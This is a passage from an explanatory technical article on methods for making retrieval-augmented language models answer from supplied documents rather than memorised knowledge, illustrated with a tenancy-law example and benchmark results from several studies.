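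### Changing how the software picks tokens

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which changes the scores from which the software picks each token. At every step the model runs twice, once with the document and once without it. The software then combines the two scores for each token:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{doc}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{closed}}$$

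Here $s_{\text{doc}}$ is the score with the document, $s_{\text{closed}}$ is the closed-book score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula is equivalent to $s_{\text{doc}} + \alpha(s_{\text{doc}} - s_{\text{closed}})$, so it boosts a token's score in proportion to how much the document raised it.

In the invented tenancy example, "written" scored 4.5 and "text" scored 5.5 with the statute in the prompt. Suppose that removing the statute takes away only the 3.5 points that the context heads gave to "text". With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is:

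| Next token | With the document | Closed-book | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "written" | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 × 4.5 − 4.5 = 4.5 |
| "text" | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2 × 5.5 − 2.0 = 9.0 |

The probability of "text" rises from 0.73 to 0.99. The method also corrects the case where the context heads contributed only 2.0 points and ordinary decoding favoured "written". "Text" then gets 2 × 4.0 − 2.0 = 6.0, and its probability rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

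However, if the document doesn't affect a token's score, the two scores are equal and the formula returns the original one. A tenant who supplies only the first sentence of section 574b and asks for the deadline would probably still get the memorised two months, because nothing in that sentence favours a different number. Context-aware decoding can strengthen a document's influence on the answer, but it can't detect that the document lacks the information needed.

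The gains also depend on the model. On passages with swapped names, the method raised the share of correct answers from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, a 2023 Meta model not trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that was trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on the same questions. Current chatbots are also trained to follow instructions, so their gains would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's.

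Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, instead adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the document. In the tenancy example, a bonus of 1 for "text" would raise its probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. A second version sets it with

$$\delta = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\,D$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. The software calculates $D$ once per answer, so it doesn't have to run the model twice for every token. A third version gives more of the bonus to tokens that the model is attending to and to those closest in meaning to the rest of the document.

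When the document agreed with what Llama-3-8B had memorised, the third version answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 66.8% for context-aware decoding. With swapped names, the third version scored only 32.4%, compared with 58.5% for context-aware decoding and 86.5% for AdaCAD, a version of context-aware decoding that adjusts $\alpha$ to the size of the conflict. A bonus raises the scores of the document's words but doesn't remove the memorised preference. It also applies regardless of what the document says about those words. If a search returns a commentary explaining that the objection no longer has to be "written", the word "written" still gets the bonus.

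These methods need the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is therefore hard to use with models available only through a company's interface.

### Changing the weights

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken memorised knowledge inside the model. They measured how many units in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were active during faithful and unfaithful answers. More units were active in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 32 during unfaithful answers. The researchers switched off the eight feed-forward layers with the largest differences, then fine-tuned the model, rewarding it for answering from the supplied text and for assigning the right answer a higher probability with the text than without it.

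They compared this with several other kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses questions with documents and correct answers. KAFT also includes documents with altered facts and treats the altered fact as the right answer. Recalling the original fact is then an error, so the model has to use the document to do well. Context-DPO shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the document's answer to the memorised one.

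The table shows the share of responses that contained the document's answer or the memorised one. The accurate documents contradicted the model's usual answer from memory, as an amended statute might. Their figures are averages over six sets of questions. The altered documents come from the question-answering part of ConFiQA, a benchmark with counterfactual texts.

| Remedy | Accurate document: its answer | Accurate document: memorised answer | Altered document: its answer | Altered document: memorised answer |
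|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 10.9% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| "Bob said" with an instruction | 55.6% | 7.9% | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| COIECD, a relative of context-aware decoding | 62.8% | 10.3% | 71.7% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 5.0% |
| KAFT | 69.2% | 6.9% | 82.0% | 5.6% |
| Context-DPO | 65.6% | 7.0% | 81.8% | 6.2% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

Every remedy appears to help a lot on the altered documents. On the accurate ones, the decoding method changed almost nothing, and the prompt lowered the shares of both document answers and memorised answers. Tests with altered facts may therefore overstate how much prompts and decoding would help with an amended statute. Some of the drop under the prompt could come from the model abstaining or phrasing its answers differently, since the measure counts only the expected answer.

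Fine-tuning was more reliable, and most of its benefit didn't require training on altered documents. Including them raised the share of answers based on the document by 1.4 percentage points when the document was accurate and by 4 points when it was altered.

The suppression in ParamMute also added little to fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned without it, the share of document answers stayed at 69.5% and memorised answers rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Suppression alone did nearly as well, with 68.6% and 6.3%. But in a separate comparison, suppression alone lowered the similarity between the model's responses and the document's answer from 0.81 to 0.63, where 1 is identical. Fine-tuning then raised it to 0.91. Switching off whole layers probably damages abilities the model needs for reading, which the later training restores.

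A model can also produce its own training data. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write faithful and unfaithful answers, then trained it to tell them apart. This improved recall of the document's answer by 6.2% over the best competing method.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) adds a reward for answers that the context supports. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward did better on FaithEval's counterfactual task than one rewarded for accuracy alone, even though its training questions came from unrelated datasets. Its average accuracy on those datasets was slightly lower. The reward requires no labelled answers, but the evaluator, like a judge model, can reward an answer for adding a memorised deadline.

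### Pretraining without names

The other remedies try to control memorised facts after the model has learned them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, July 2026) reports results from trying to prevent the learning by replacing names in the pretraining text with placeholders.

A program looked for the names of people, places, organisations, products, laws and other entities, and replaced each one with a placeholder such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document. A model trained on the masked text can learn how biographies are written without learning where Barack Obama was born. When someone uses the model, the software masks the names in the question and the document in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

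The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch with the same design, text and training budget, but masked the text for only one model in each pair. They then fine-tuned each model on every test. Masking removed nearly all the closed-book knowledge they measured. On SQuAD questions asked without the passages, a three-billion-parameter model scored 39.7% when trained without masking and 1.9% when trained with it.

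When the models had documents, the masked ones did better. The next table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 billion tokens, answering from Wikipedia passages found by keyword search.

| Test | Standard model: score | Masked model: score | Standard model: abstained | Masked model: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
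| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

When the models could decide whether to search, the masked one searched more often on Natural Questions (56% of the time compared with 41%) and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% compared with 21.5%).

Whether forgetting facts caused the improvement is less clear. Cohen and colleagues also continued pretraining a standard model on masked text. Its average score on reading tasks rose from 43.1 to 46.8, close to the 48.1 of a model trained on masked text from the start. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, so it kept most of its memorised facts. Practice with masked text may matter more than not knowing the facts, although this model also had extra training. Masking may also make the test easier, because a passage with three placeholders for people offers only three candidates for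 a "who" question.

The experiments were also small. No model had more than 3 billion parameters, and no training run used more than 20 billion tokens, about 1/750 of Llama 3.1's corpus. Nobody knows whether the benefit would persist at commercial scale or without fine-tuning for each task.

A more basic limitation for legal texts is that the program masks only names. It missed 10% to 13% of them, deliberately left numbers and dates unmasked, and did not mask ordinary words. Sentences such as "The tenant must object in writing" and "The deadline is two months before the lease ends" contain no names, so a model trained on the masked text could still memorise both rules. A version for statutes would have to hide deadlines, amounts and formal requirements, and it isn't clear how much a model could learn about law from the remaining text.

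A model with so little memorised knowledge is of little use when the search finds nothing, though that may be acceptable for a tool that should answer only from documents.

### Building checks around the model

An operator can control what goes into the prompt and what reaches the user without changing the model. For laws and policies, this starts with keeping dated versions and supplying only the one that applies, as Prior and colleagues' date filter does.

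If several versions must appear together, each should carry its dates. In *MisleadQA*, when the correct passage was also in the prompt, a true passage about the wrong year misled the models only 0.9% of the time, while a false passage about the right year misled them 21.0% of the time. An undated copy of the old section 574b resembles the false passage, because nothing in it shows that it no longer applies. Wang and colleagues didn't test undated text, so the benefit of date labels is an inference. They did find that the false passage misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct one and 3.9% when it came after. The first passage was also closer to the question in their prompts, so either its position or its closeness could explain the difference.

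The software can require the model to quote the document beside each claim and hold back any claim without a quote. Applied strictly, this rule would block legitimate inferences, such as calculating a date, so the software could send claims without a quote to a person instead of deleting them.

The operator also needs a rule for abstaining and a way to test whether the system follows it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses "canary" questions, whose answers the tester has confirmed are absent from the collection. A system that answers one breaks the rule, even if the answer is true.

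Another option is to repair answers after the model has written them. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), rewriting unsupported claims reduced the share of answers labelled hallucinatory by 28.4 percentage points as measured by one judge model, 20.9 by a second and 1.5 by a third. Repairs can also introduce problems. A method that replaced claims with sentences from the source replaced a claim about ambiance with a sentence about the menu. Deleting a claim avoids this, but one deletion removed a supported detail along with an unsupported date.

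In *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025) propose particularly strict rules for a system that would help courts with medical cases. Japanese civil judges decide cases on the claims and evidence the parties submit, and the law restricts their use of private knowledge. Doctors advise the judges on technical questions, and a language model in that role could introduce facts that neither party had submitted or had a chance to contest.

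The proposed system would search only sources that medical experts have critically reviewed and that both parties can consult. It would treat an answer as inappropriate if the information came from pretraining. The sources would also have to match the legal issue. Whether a doctor was negligent depends on medical knowledge at the time of the treatment, but whether the treatment caused the harm depends on the latest knowledge when oral proceedings close. A system that always used the newest guideline would therefore get the question of negligence wrong.

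The proposal has no experimental results yet. Its rule about pretraining is difficult to enforce because existing attribution methods can't reliably separate memorised knowledge from the document's contribution. A court could more easily enforce a weaker rule requiring every claim to be supported by a permitted source. Under that rule, an answer could still include a fact from pretraining, but the parties would have a source to examine and dispute.

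### What an outsider can use

None of these remedies requires an audit of the pretraining corpus. Prompts, dated sources, quotations, canary questions and human review work with any model that accepts text. Context-aware decoding and Context-Fidelity Boosting need access to the model's scores, while ParamMute and other fine-tuning need access to its weights or a developer that offers training as a service. Masking names requires the corpus, but a program can do it without anyone knowing which facts the text contains.

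Searching the corpus would still help a developer decide which facts to alter when it trains a model on altered documents.

### When the document is wrong

A model that always follows the document will also follow an outdated policy, a typing error or a passage someone planted to mislead it. The model's memorised knowledge sometimes protects users from such errors.

The second prompt in *FutureBench* weakened that protection, even though it included an instruction to check the passage. For events before the cutoffs, it raised the share of o4-mini's answers that repeated the false passage from 33.9% to 87.0%. The check was mainly for relevance, sufficiency and consistency, and a fluent false story can have all three. The prompt also made models too cautious with true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

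Lai and Huang also tried a prompt warning the model that the text might be misleading and telling it to trust its own knowledge when the two conflicted. Depending on the model, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the original prompt's. The new prompt helped much less on questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, where o4-mini still repeated 75.2% of the false answers.

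This remedy would work poorly for amended law, though it seems to take almost no effort to apply. The questions were about past news events, whose answers seldom change, so a true passage rarely contradicted a correct memory. The current section 574b contradicts the old signature rule, so a model that remembered the old rule and followed the prompt would answer with the old rule even when given the current text.

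Which source to trust depends on how often each is wrong. Let $m$ be the chance that the memorised answer is wrong and $d$ the chance that the document is wrong, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. If exactly one source is right, the probability that it is the document is

$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d)+d(1-m)}$$

This exceeds one half whenever $m > d$. If 5% of memorised rules are out of date and 1% of the texts in a well-kept legal collection are wrong, the document is right in about 84% of such conflicts. If 1% of memorised facts and 10% of pages from an open web search are wrong, the document is right in only 8%. An instruction to follow the document therefore makes more sense for a company's approved policies than for web search results.

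The calculation applies only when the user wants to know what is true. If a tenant asks what a landlord's letter says, the model should report it faithfully and mention any conflict separately: "The letter says you must object in writing. This may be based on an older version of the law, so it's worth checking the current section 574b."
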